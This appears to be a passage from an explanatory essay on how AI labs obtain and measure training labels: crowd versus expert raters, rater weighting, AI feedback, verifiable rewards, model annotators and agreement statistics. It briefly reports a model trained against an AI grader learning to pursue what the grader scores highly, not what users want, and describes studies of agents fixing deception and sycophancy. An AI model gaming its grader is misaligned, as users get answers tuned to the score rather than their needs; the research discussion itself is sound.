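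Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict the headline ratings, six for emotions and one for overall positivity or negativity, from the words. On five of the seven, it did better when trained on one non-expert label per headline than on a single expert's labels. They suggest that one expert's habits affect all of that expert's labels, whereas the non-expert labels came from several people. The explanation is reasonable, but all of these programs predicted the ratings poorly, so the comparison is weak evidence about what a good model would learn.

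The tasks also suited a crowd, because the researchers picked work that they expected non-experts to manage, and every answer was a number or a choice from a short list. But they also found a cheap way to use experts. They measured each worker against a small set of expert labels and weighted the votes accordingly, which raised accuracy by 4.0 points on the sentence task and 3.4 points on a task about the order of events.

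### Weighting raters during training

Dawid and Skene's method produces a cleaned-up set of labels, and training comes afterwards. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do both at once. Their method gives each rater *i* a reliability β between 0 and 1, which it learns along with the model's weights. If there are *K* possible labels and the language model itself gives label *y* a probability of *m*(*y*), the probability that the rater chooses *y* is

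$$P(\text{rater } i \text{ chooses } y) = \beta_i\, m(y) + (1-\beta_i)\cdot\frac{1}{K}$$

A rater with β = 1 labels as the model predicts, and a rater with β = 0 guesses at random.

Suppose the model gives a comment a 5% chance of being toxic, and a rater marks it toxic. With two possible labels and a rater reliability of 0.8, the formula gives that label a probability of 14%. Because the label is unlikely, training pushes the model towards the rater's view. With a reliability of 0.1, the probability rises to 45.5% because the rater is mostly guessing, and the push on the model is about 26 times weaker.

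The table gives the accuracy of a 250-million-parameter model after training on real crowd labels, with several labels for each item.

| Dataset | Every label, equal weight | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks on Wikipedia | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Toxic comments on Wikipedia | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Film reviews | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
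| GoEmotions | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |

For two of these datasets, taking a majority vote was worse than training on every label, including contradictory ones. The gains from REALM are probably larger than a lab would normally see, because the researchers created a wide spread of reliability by keeping only the workers who agreed most and least with the reference labels (150 of each for personal attacks). REALM also works when each comment has just one label, which makes voting impossible. It then reached 92.4% on personal attacks, against 84.7% for ordinary training.

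Weighting the raters made no difference on GoEmotions, the dataset in which Surge's team judged 30% of the labels wrong. Ghiasvand and colleagues included it as a control because its raters were all of similar quality. Weighting helps when some raters are better than others, but it can't do much about slang that most of them misread. The models were also small and picked from a fixed list of labels, which is a very different task from writing tax advice.

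The largest crowd available to a lab is its own customers. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions. But many users click carelessly, so they propose drawing one answer from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer 80% of the time, then a user who picks it 50% of the time is probably clicking at random, and the lab can drop that user's votes. In simulations with 400 artificial users, dropping the least attentive fifth raised the trained model's win rate over the original by one to six percentage points.

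But Anna asked her question because she didn't know the answer, so she can judge whether a reply deals with her situation and whether she understands it, but not whether it has the rule right. The filter would also classify someone who sincerely preferred the weaker model's style as careless. Cai and Li propose grouping users by such differences in preference, though a lab would first have to know the groups.

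### Labelling restaurant reviews

*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compares language models that use expert and non-expert labels for the same training sentences, which none of the experiments above does. Crowdworkers, students, a language model and an expert labelled the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews, and the researchers trained or prompted several models with each set of labels. Two experienced annotators separately labelled 924 other sentences for testing.

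The task had two versions. In the easier one, the rater chose which topics a sentence mentions (food, service, ambience, price or the restaurant in general) and whether the opinion of each is positive, negative, neutral or mixed. In the harder one, the rater also marked the exact words that name the thing being reviewed. Three crowdworkers, paid £9 an hour, labelled each sentence, and the researchers took a majority vote. They did the same with three students and with five runs of Google's Gemma model.

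The table shows F1 scores averaged over the four models the researchers tried on each version. F1 combines the share of correct labels that a model finds with the share of its labels that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

| Who labelled the training sentences | Choosing topics and opinions | Also marking the words |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 82.1 | 57.0 |
| Students | 82.2 | 61.4 |
| Language model | 81.8 | 62.5 |
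| Expert | 82.7 | 65.1 |

The choice of rater hardly mattered when raters only had to choose from lists: the expert's labels scored 0.1 to 1.3 points higher than the crowd's, depending on the model, and the students' labels scored highest with one model. The expert's lead over the crowd grew to 5 to 13 points when raters also had to mark words. Even that task is easy by professional standards, since anyone who has eaten in a restaurant can do it.

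"Expert" also means less here than it does in Mercor's advertising. The expert was one doctoral student who had experience of this kind of labelling and had helped to curate the original dataset. The expert reviewed the existing labels, accepting 1,333, revising 92 and removing 10. The expert's set is therefore the old dataset with one more check, and the work required knowledge of the labelling rules rather than of food. The people who labelled the test sentences had similar experience and may have had similar habits about where a phrase begins and ends, which would inflate the expert's score. The students were also at a disadvantage because two of them misread the instructions and marked topics as "neutral" when a sentence never mentioned them, and the researchers kept those labels as a realistic kind of error.

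The way voting works may explain the larger gap on the harder version. Crowdworkers often marked too many words or split one phrase into several. If one person marks "pasta", another "the pasta" and a third "pasta with truffles", no two labels match, so the vote can't select one. The crowd's set did have noticeably fewer labels than the expert's.

That seriously limits the statistical argument, because much of what labs now buy looks more like marking words than choosing from a list. A lab can't take a majority vote of five different replies to Anna, or of five rubrics. It could ask a crowd to vote on which reply is best, but someone has to write a good one first.

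### Raters as representatives

The discussion so far has covered only how accurate raters are, as if they were measuring instruments. This makes less sense when a question has no correct answer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time for. They can provide evidence about facts or about what the public thinks. Or they can have authority, meaning that their decision counts because of whom they represent, whether or not it matches some independent standard.

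| Role of the rater | Whom to choose | How to treat disagreement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developers would | As error | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Usually as error | Is this dose of a medicine correct? |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | As part of the answer | Is it offensive to repeat a word from a popular song? |
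| Authority | A random or representative sample | As a dispute to settle by a fair procedure | Should the chatbot state who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? |

A developer who only wants evidence about public opinion can allow a word even after learning that most people find it offensive. Under the authority model, the developer agrees in advance to accept the raters' decision, much as a government accepts the rulings of an independent agency. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature".

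This argument supports using ordinary raters, but it doesn't justify how labs have usually hired them. OpenAI's researchers wrote of InstructGPT that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing raters. This makes raters an extension of the lab's own judgment and removes the people whose disagreement would matter most to a legislature. Anthropic's early work came closer to treating raters as independent by letting crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, but it chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. In Coyne's view, a single crowdworker has no authority over anyone. A group gets authority by being a random or representative sample, and probably only if the company agrees to be bound by its decisions.

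There are also reasons not to let representatives of the public decide. A company has some right to choose its own product's tone. It may also be harder to hold responsible for harm if it can say that the public's representatives made the decision, especially if it quietly kept control of the result. Coyne thinks the case for giving the public authority is strongest on politically controversial questions, where a few developers would otherwise decide for everyone.

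### Whose preferences reach the model

Raters' backgrounds matter because people from different backgrounds give different ratings. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that ratings of politeness and offensiveness vary significantly between demographic groups, with the largest differences between age groups.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than White participants. The researchers then trained seven models of up to 14 billion parameters on balanced subsets of these ratings. Women's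 ratings produced less toxic models than men's, and liberal and White participants' ratings produced models that scored higher for emotional awareness. In each case, the stricter group's ratings improved the score by 3 to 5 percentage points more. People within each group also disagreed considerably, so filling quotas for gender, race and politics would capture only some of the variety in people's ratings.

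The method of combining ratings made a bigger difference. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.158 for a majority vote. This may be partly because keeping every rating leaves more training data, but averaging leaves only one rating per answer, as a majority vote does, and it reduced toxicity by 0.229. If three people rate an answer 1, 1 and 5 for toxicity, a majority vote records a 1 and discards the objection, while the average rounds to 2. Using only the answers on which all raters agreed reduced toxicity by only 0.039, though raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, so little training data remained.

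These results don't settle whose ratings a lab should use. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity of the trained models. "Less toxic" therefore refers to one fixed standard, and the groups disagree about what that standard should be. A rater who thinks the women's ratings were too strict has no reason to accept the score.

A representative sample of raters also needs varied answers to choose between. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study from Meta, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday chatbot requests, participants chose among answers that expressed different values, and their preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then put the same requests to 21 language models, whose English answers leaned almost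 entirely towards secular values and self-expression and matched only 41% of participants' preferences.

Their example is a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If a lab samples four answers from a typical model, all four are likely to be secular, and a religious rater can only pick the one she dislikes least. On average, 15% of sets of four answers included one with traditional values. When the researchers asked a model to write four responses that represent diverse values, the share rose to 60%. Responses from one model prompted this way were better training data for learning varied preferences than ordinary samples from all 21 models.

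### The facts under a value judgement

People who favour expert data have a good reply to the argument from authority: most judgements of value depend on facts. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One answer warns of depression, diabetes or even a brain tumour, another gently refers the user to a doctor, and a third promises that the user is healthy and just needs sleep. Which is best depends on how much weight a rater gives to accuracy, referring people to experts and not frightening them.

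The public may well have a claim to decide how blunt a chatbot should be, but whether particular symptoms can be a sign of diabetes is a question of fact. A rater who picks the reassuring answer because she wrongly believes it's true has made a medical mistake, and a representative sample of people making the same mistake has no more authority over the facts than she has. Her recorded choice doesn't show whether she made that mistake or preferred comfort to accuracy.

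The reply also has limits, because knowing about diabetes doesn't give a doctor special authority on how much to frighten people. People without a degree can also have relevant knowledge. Coyne notes that sometimes only people in a particular situation can foresee how an answer would harm them, which is a reason to want a varied group of raters even on questions of fact.

Coyne recommends splitting the question into parts and choosing different raters for each. In Anna's case, a tax attorney would check the dates and the residence rule, and ordinary homeowners would judge whether the warning is clear or needlessly alarming. This takes more work than a single click, and someone still has to decide how to weigh clarity against completeness when they conflict. That is another question of value, so the lab again has to choose between its own judgement, evidence about what people want, and a decision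 by their representatives.

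## The case for replacing human labels with models and automatic checks

Asking a tax attorney about Anna's dates and a panel of homeowners about the tone of the warning still takes a lot of people. Another view is that both kinds of human label are temporary. Models can already do much of the labelling for less money, and programs can check some answers without human judgement. Human labels may also become less reliable as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) predicts in its research agenda that people will be unable to evaluate highly capable systems on high-stakes tasks. If so, hiring better experts only delays the problem. Even Foody, who sells expert work, makes exceptions for mathematics, some coding and cybersecurity, so much of the disagreement is about how many other fields will become exceptions.

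### Letting a model compare the answers

The most direct substitute keeps the preference comparison and puts a language model in the rater's place, which researchers call AI feedback. Anthropic introduced the best-known version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. The developers write principles in ordinary language, and training then goes like this:

1. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer in light of a principle, and rewrites it.
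2. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers, which take the place of human demonstrations.
3. The newly trained model writes two answers to each of many further prompts.
4. A model reads a principle and both answers, and gives a probability that the first answer fits the principle better.
5. The developers train a reward model on these probabilities and use it for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

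For Anna's question, a principle might be "Choose the answer that warns the user about any deadline that affects the decision." Suppose the model gives a probability *q* that the reply with the August deadline is better, and the reward model scores that reply *d* points above the other. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -q\log\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}\right) - (1-q)\log\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{d}}\right)$$

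If *q* is 0.8, the loss is lowest when the gap is about 1.4 points. A person's click counts as *q* = 1, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. Training therefore reflects the model's uncertainty but not a person's, because a click doesn't record it.

People still write the principles. In *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)*, a paper from Meta, Wang, Stevens and colleagues (2024) say that developers keep human oversight in such methods through a curated set of examples, rules or principles. A few sentences replace thousands of raters' judgements, so whoever writes them has far more influence than any single rater had. In Coyne's terms, this extends the developers' own judgement. It gives the public no authority unless the public helps to write the principles.

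A model's mistakes are also harder to cancel out than a crowd's. If the model lacks the residence rule, it may prefer the smoother reply every time, so asking it five times may not correct the error as asking five people could. A principle about deadlines can prompt the model to look for one, but doesn't supply the date. A model in training can also learn to produce whatever the grading model scores highly. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, but it is consistent with the failure one would expect from training against an AI grader.

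### Letting a program check the answer

With a verifiable reward, nobody has to compare answers. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released alongside R1 in January 2025, made the method famous. DeepSeek started from a model that had only been pretrained and showed it no worked solutions. The model received a problem, wrote out its reasoning, and put its final answer in a marked place. A program compared that answer with the answer key, and GRPO made the successful attempts more likely. The model learned from this signal alone to reason at length, including stopping to reconsider an approach that wasn't working, which researchers nicknamed the "aha moment".

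This removes the need for demonstrations, but someone still has to choose the problems. According to *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), such runs typically use tens of thousands of prompts and thousands of training steps. Developers usually have to match the prompts carefully to the starting model's ability, or the gains level off. Each problem also needs a correct answer. For competition mathematics, people had already supplied these answers for other reasons.

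R1 used demonstrations again, but a model wrote most of them. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) explains that long runs of reinforcement learning can become unstable and degrade a model's output, so DeepSeek and several other developers train in rounds. At the end of a round, they collect solutions from the trained model and use them to train the original checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). The next round starts from this improved model. Developers also train smaller models on a large model's solutions, which is called distillation. For small models, this works better than reinforcement learning and costs less.

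### Worked solutions by people and by models

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model learns more from reasoning written by expert mathematicians than from reasoning written by another model. They asked former math competitors, by then students, professors and engineers, to solve 50 problems from a forum for competition mathematics and record their thinking in great detail. They also had QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, solve the same problems. They then trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on each set of solutions and tested them on 256 recent competition problems.

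| Training examples | Number | Average accuracy of one attempt | Accuracy of a majority vote over 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model's solutions | 50 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| People's solutions, first version | 50 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| People's solutions, fourth version | 50 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Fourth version after editing by a model | 50 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| An ordinary model's solutions | 4,953 | 11.5% | 14.5% |

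A specialised mathematics model more than twice the size got 11.7% of single attempts right, a lower score than that of the model trained on just twenty of QwQ's solutions.

The people tried hard to improve their solutions, revising them three times, but none of the changes helped. In the second version they divided each solution into stages with headings such as "But wait...". In the third they began with simple special cases, as a teacher might. In the fourth they put the steps in the order in which someone might discover them, because they had noticed that people tend to solve a problem first and write it up afterwards, stating conclusions before the steps that led to them.

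Du and colleagues suspect that the human solutions were harder to learn from because their writers had different styles. The solutions worked better after a model had edited them, which fits this explanation. Correct answers mattered surprisingly little. 50 of QwQ's solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as 50 with right ones. Deleting phrases like "but wait" also made little difference. Solutions seem to be useful because of the way they explore and check ideas, which the volunteers couldn't reproduce on request.

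The gap may also have arisen because QwQ belongs to the same family as the model being trained, which could have made its writing easier to imitate. Fifty solutions is also a tiny dataset, and Du and colleagues remain hopeful about carefully edited human reasoning. Still, the result is bad news for anyone who wants to sell handwritten solutions to competition problems. It has little bearing on whether experts should set problems or judge answers, since a mathematician can do both well without being able to write out her reasoning in a form that a model learns well from.

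*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025) raised a different doubt about learning without a teacher. It argued that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards only draws out reasoning the starting model was already capable of, while distillation from a stronger model adds new reasoning patterns. It compared the two methods using 7-billion-parameter models, so it is weak evidence about what frontier labs can do in late 2026.

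### Proofs that a computer can check

An answer key checks only the final answer, so an attempt with two errors that cancel out earns the full reward. Answer keys also can't be used for problems that nobody has solved. Machine-checked proof avoids both difficulties.

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. The user writes a theorem and its proof in enough detail for a small program, the kernel, to check that every step follows from the rules of logic. Lean can score an attempt as 1 if the proof is complete and every step holds, and 0 otherwise. It needs the statement of the theorem but no reference solution, and it can check proofs longer than anyone would be willing to read.

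In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported hearing of a proof made with Claude in Lean, a proof checker, and promised to cover it the following week. No data company could have sold a lab a solution. A finished proof doesn't reveal how Anthropic trained Claude, but Lean can check attempts during training too. Mathematics is therefore the strongest current case for doing without human labels, because Lean can grade attempts at problems that no expert has solved.

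The reward is all or nothing, however, so a model learns nothing from a theorem it never proves. Training therefore needs theorems that the model can prove some of the time, and people or models have to write them.

Someone also has to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a person who forgets this can state a theorem quite different from the one she meant. If her assumptions contradict each other, every conclusion follows from them, and Lean will accept a worthless proof. Checking the statement takes expertise, but usually much less time than checking the proof.

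Most work offers nothing comparable to check. A program could apply the residence rule to Anna's dates and calculate when she stops qualifying, but it can't prove that a good adviser would mention this, or how firmly. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) say in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that simple rules often fail to capture complex human preferences, which is why they kept collecting comparisons.

### Models as annotators

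Models overtook crowdworkers at simple labeling years ago. Wang, Stevens and colleagues recount that in 2023 ChatGPT did better than Mechanical Turk workers at tasks such as judging whether a text is relevant, what it is about and which side it takes. It cost about a twentieth as much per label.

Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, tested whether models could also replace experts. They gave the models 200 multiple-choice items from each of five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine, along with the same guidelines the original experts had used. With plain instructions, four models agreed with the experts' labels 64% to 69% of the time on average. Agreement varied widely between datasets, from 43–47% on one legal dataset to 84–87% on another, which consisted of contracts.

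Asking the models to reason step by step slightly lowered their average accuracy. Letting three models discuss their answers raised it, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its answer, even when the others were right. All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may well do better. The experts' labels were also a consensus, which a single expert wouldn't have matched every time, and Tseng and colleagues didn't measure how often one would.

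A more recent experiment shows how a little expert time can go a long way. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, worked with transcripts of tutoring sessions, in which the task was to name the tutor's strategy in each remark. Two experts had spent six months writing and revising a codebook, the set of instructions for choosing labels. He and colleagues went back to its first draft and had six language models use it to label 6,595 remarks. They then measured how much the models disagreed about each one:

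$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

Here *n* is the number of models and *p* is the share of them that chose label *c*. With six models, *D* is 0 if they all choose the same label, 0.39 if they split evenly between two labels, and 1 if each chooses a different label. Experts labelled some of the most disputed remarks and explained their choices, and a language model then rewrote the codebook based on their answers.

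Models using the new codebook matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the version that took six months. The new codebook took experts only a few additional hours, though they already knew the task. He and colleagues also tried two methods in which a model revises the instructions without expert input. Both produced less accurate labels than the unrevised first draft.

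### Forty million comparisons

Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company Skywork AI combined people and models on a much larger scale. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, many of doubtful quality, to train a reward model on the good ones.

The researchers began with about a million pairs of answers, which they worked through in eight rounds. People labelled some pairs under a strict protocol, and language models labelled others. The researchers trained a reward model on the models' labels and tested it on the people's. For each pair where it picked the wrong answer, they looked for eight similar pairs to label next. Where it picked the right answer with probability *p*, they looked for 8(1 − *p*) pairs, rounded up, so four at 60% and one at 90%. Language models labelled the new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The remaining tens of millions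 of pairs went through automatic checks without further human work, and 26 million pairs were kept.

The best of the resulting reward models has 8 billion parameters and beat every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks, including models with as many as 70 billion. An early version trained on 290,000 of the selected pairs had already outperformed the previous best. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs produced no improvement over the starting model.

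Liu and colleagues varied the method within a single round to measure what people and language models each contributed. The reward model's average score rose by 0.1 points, which could be chance, when language models alone filtered the new pairs, and by 2.3 points when people did. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points over language models alone.

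This sounds like a clear win for people, but a second experiment complicates it. The same annotators worked under three sets of conditions:

| What the annotators had | Gain in the reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| Also a model's notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 3.2 |

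People who had to rely on their own knowledge did only 0.4 points better than the language models, and that difference may mean nothing because the sets of pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points. Most of the gain came from letting people look things up, run code through a model and then decide for themselves. In 2025 the best rater was a person using a model, and it's hard to say how much each contributed to the result. Liu and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak as judges, in which case newer ones would narrow the gap.

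### Knowing which ideas are worth trying

Choosing what to work on might be the last decision people hand over to models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge research proposals in AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience gave scores from 1 to 5 to 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

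At first the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% for scores given after discussion and with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated human accuracy of 77%. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 60%. The others scored as low as 41%, and none was clearly better than chance.

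Fable 5 seems to have gone wrong by focusing on how well each proposal answered its question. Both the researchers and the models had instructions not to do this, but the models often did. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it did much worse than chance on the other 18. A better prompt might fix some of these errors.

The 77% is also a modest standard, because it measures agreement with other researchers. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, and a reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. But a test from November 2026 supports the same conclusion. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared proposals by six models with papers that researchers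 went on to publish in the same fields. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the models' proposals lower, most of all on their chance of success.

The result is very different when agents can test their ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published in the same month as *TASTE*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for half an hour on one chip, and receive a score. The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed. Moving from 60% to 80%, for example, closes half the gap. A team's overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method that failed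 to improve one of them got zero.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on an idea. They covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic. Starting the agents with a researcher's idea didn't improve their results.

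The contest heavily favored the agents. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have looked good by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat it as a direct comparison. Still, being able to make 150 attempts is a real advantage, and an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

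The agents also needed little data. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8. Its best set had about 2,400 examples, drawn from simple templates and public datasets, and brought the checkpoint to 65% on a test of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Meta had used over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat. The two amounts of data aren't quite comparable, because the checkpoint had already had some alignment training and the experiment covered only those ten faults.

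The two studies suggest that models are poor at guessing which research will be valued by experts, but good at finding what works when they have a test for it. People had chosen the faults and built most of the tests. Chen and colleagues propose the same division of labour for the future, and warn that the agents have no target to work towards when a fault is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

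Anthropic has also tried agents on the problem that AISI describes. The agents had to find ways of training a strong model on labels from a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise models that know more than they do. On a set of chat data, their best method closed 97% of the gap between the weaker model's performance and that of the strong model trained on the true labels. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Such a method would get much more out of imperfect human labels, but computing the 97% required the true labels, which nobody will have for work that no person can judge.

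## How the quality of training data is measured

Labs have little reason to buy labels they already have, so they can't check most of the data they buy against the true labels. The cheapest alternative is to give the same items to two people and count how often they agree. The most expensive is to train a model on the data and see whether it gets better.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters mark 100 comments as toxic or harmless and agree on 85 of them. Two people clicking at random would agree on about 50, so some of the 85 matches are luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

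$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Suppose two raters label 100 comments as toxic or harmless and agree on 85. If both call half the comments toxic, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.70. If both call 90% of the comments harmless, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa is only about 0.17. In the second case, each rater marks about ten comments as toxic, but only two or three of them are the same comments, so their labels would be of little use to a lab training a model to spot toxicity.

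On a graded scale, some disagreements are worse than others. Weighted kappa gives each pair of ratings *i* and *j* a penalty *w*, often the squared distance between them, so that ratings one step apart cost 1 and ratings three steps apart cost 9:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}$$

*O* is the share of items that received ratings *i* and *j*, and *E* is the share to expect by chance. Krippendorff's alpha works in a similar way:

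$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole dataset. Alpha can be calculated for any number of raters and when some ratings are missing, which helps when each crowdworker labels only some of the items. For the toxic comments, it gives almost the same results as kappa.

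Correcting for chance also makes different projects easier to compare. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project, the researchers agreed with their hired raters 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on summaries. Random guessing would have produced 25% agreement, rather than the 50% expected when raters choose between two answers. After correcting for chance, agreement on summaries is about 0.28, compared with about 0.46 for raters who agree on 73% of two-way choices.

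### From agreement to accuracy

When two people choose between two answers, they agree if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, their agreement *A* is

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

Agreement of 73% therefore means that each rater is right about 84% of the time, and agreement of 63% means about 75%.

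The InstructGPT raters whose choices went into training agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, according to Ouyang and colleagues. The crowdworkers behind Anthropic's 2022 assistant were compared with Anthropic's researchers rather than with one another, and agreed with them about 63% of the time. If the researchers were right 84% of the time, the crowdworkers were right only about 69% of the time.

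OpenAI's screening test does not seem to explain the difference. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them, and its members agreed with each other more often than the screened group did, 77.3% of the time. Agreement also depends heavily on which answers people compare. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the closest comparisons to about 85% at the other extreme. OpenAI's own researchers agreed with each other on summaries only 73% of the time, so that may be close to the highest rate anyone could expect on such a task.

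The same project provides a rough check on the formula. A single rater's label matched the researchers' 72% of the time, and the most common label from three raters matched it 77% of the time. If everyone is equally accurate and errs independently, the formula predicts about 78% for three raters. Independence seems a reasonable assumption there, although a mistake that raters and researchers shared would not show up in these numbers.

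### When raters agree and are wrong

The formula has a second solution, in which raters who are each right 16% of the time also agree 73% of the time, because they usually make the same mistake. The raters who labeled "hell yeah my brother" as annoyance could have agreed perfectly and still been wrong.

Chen's distrust of agreement between raters, which he explained to Weights & Biases, covers mathematics as well as poetry. The validity of a proof isn't a matter of taste, but raters can agree about a proof and both be wrong. If one mathematician in five would notice a subtle error in a proof, two mathematicians chosen at random will agree about the proof 68% of the time, nearly always because both missed the error. A company that drops raters for disagreeing with their colleagues might therefore drop those who find such errors.

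For the poem, high agreement could even be a bad sign, because the easiest way to get five people to agree is to have them check simple features, such as the number of lines and whether the word "moon" appears, instead of judging how good the poem is.

Low agreement can help find unclear instructions. Two annotators labelled the restaurant reviews that Donhauser and colleagues used for testing. After each batch of about 185 sentences, the annotators compared their work, discussed the disagreements and rewrote the guidelines. Agreement was measured with F1 rather than kappa, a common choice when the task is to mark words and chance agreement is hard to define.

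### What 0.89 means in NVIDIA's dataset

*HelpSteer3-Preference*, the NVIDIA dataset with specialist raters, has over 40,000 samples and a weighted kappa of 0.890. Wang and colleagues treat anything above 0.8 as strong reliability. They attribute the high score to careful recruitment, quality control and the filtering they did before calculating kappa.

The filtering probably matters a great deal. The researchers dropped every sample that any rater had marked "neither is valid". For the rest, they kept the three ratings that agreed most and discarded the sample if even those were more than two points apart. Suppose two of five raters prefer the first answer, one of them strongly, and the other three prefer the second. If those three ratings are the closest to one another, the researchers would delete the other two ratings and record a clear win for the second answer.

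When five raters each pick a winner, at least three must favour the same answer. Those three can differ by at most two points, from "slightly better" to "much better", so the rules never discard such a sample for disagreement. Even if all five raters chose at random among the six grades of preference, keeping the three closest ratings would produce a weighted kappa above 0.8. The real labels are clearly not random, because models trained on them do well. But a kappa of 0.890 is very weak evidence about the raters, and one calculated before the filtering would be much more informative.

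It doesn't show a benefit from specialists either. Kappa was 0.894 for science questions and 0.897 for code, both of which specialists rated, and 0.896 for general questions, which needed no specialists.

### Test items and blind solving

A lab can measure raters' accuracy on a few items with known answers instead of their agreement with each other. Some projects do this before hiring. In *HREF* (2024), annotators had to choose correctly on at least nine of ten pairs whose answers were easy to tell apart. Someone clicking at random would pass such a test about 1% of the time.

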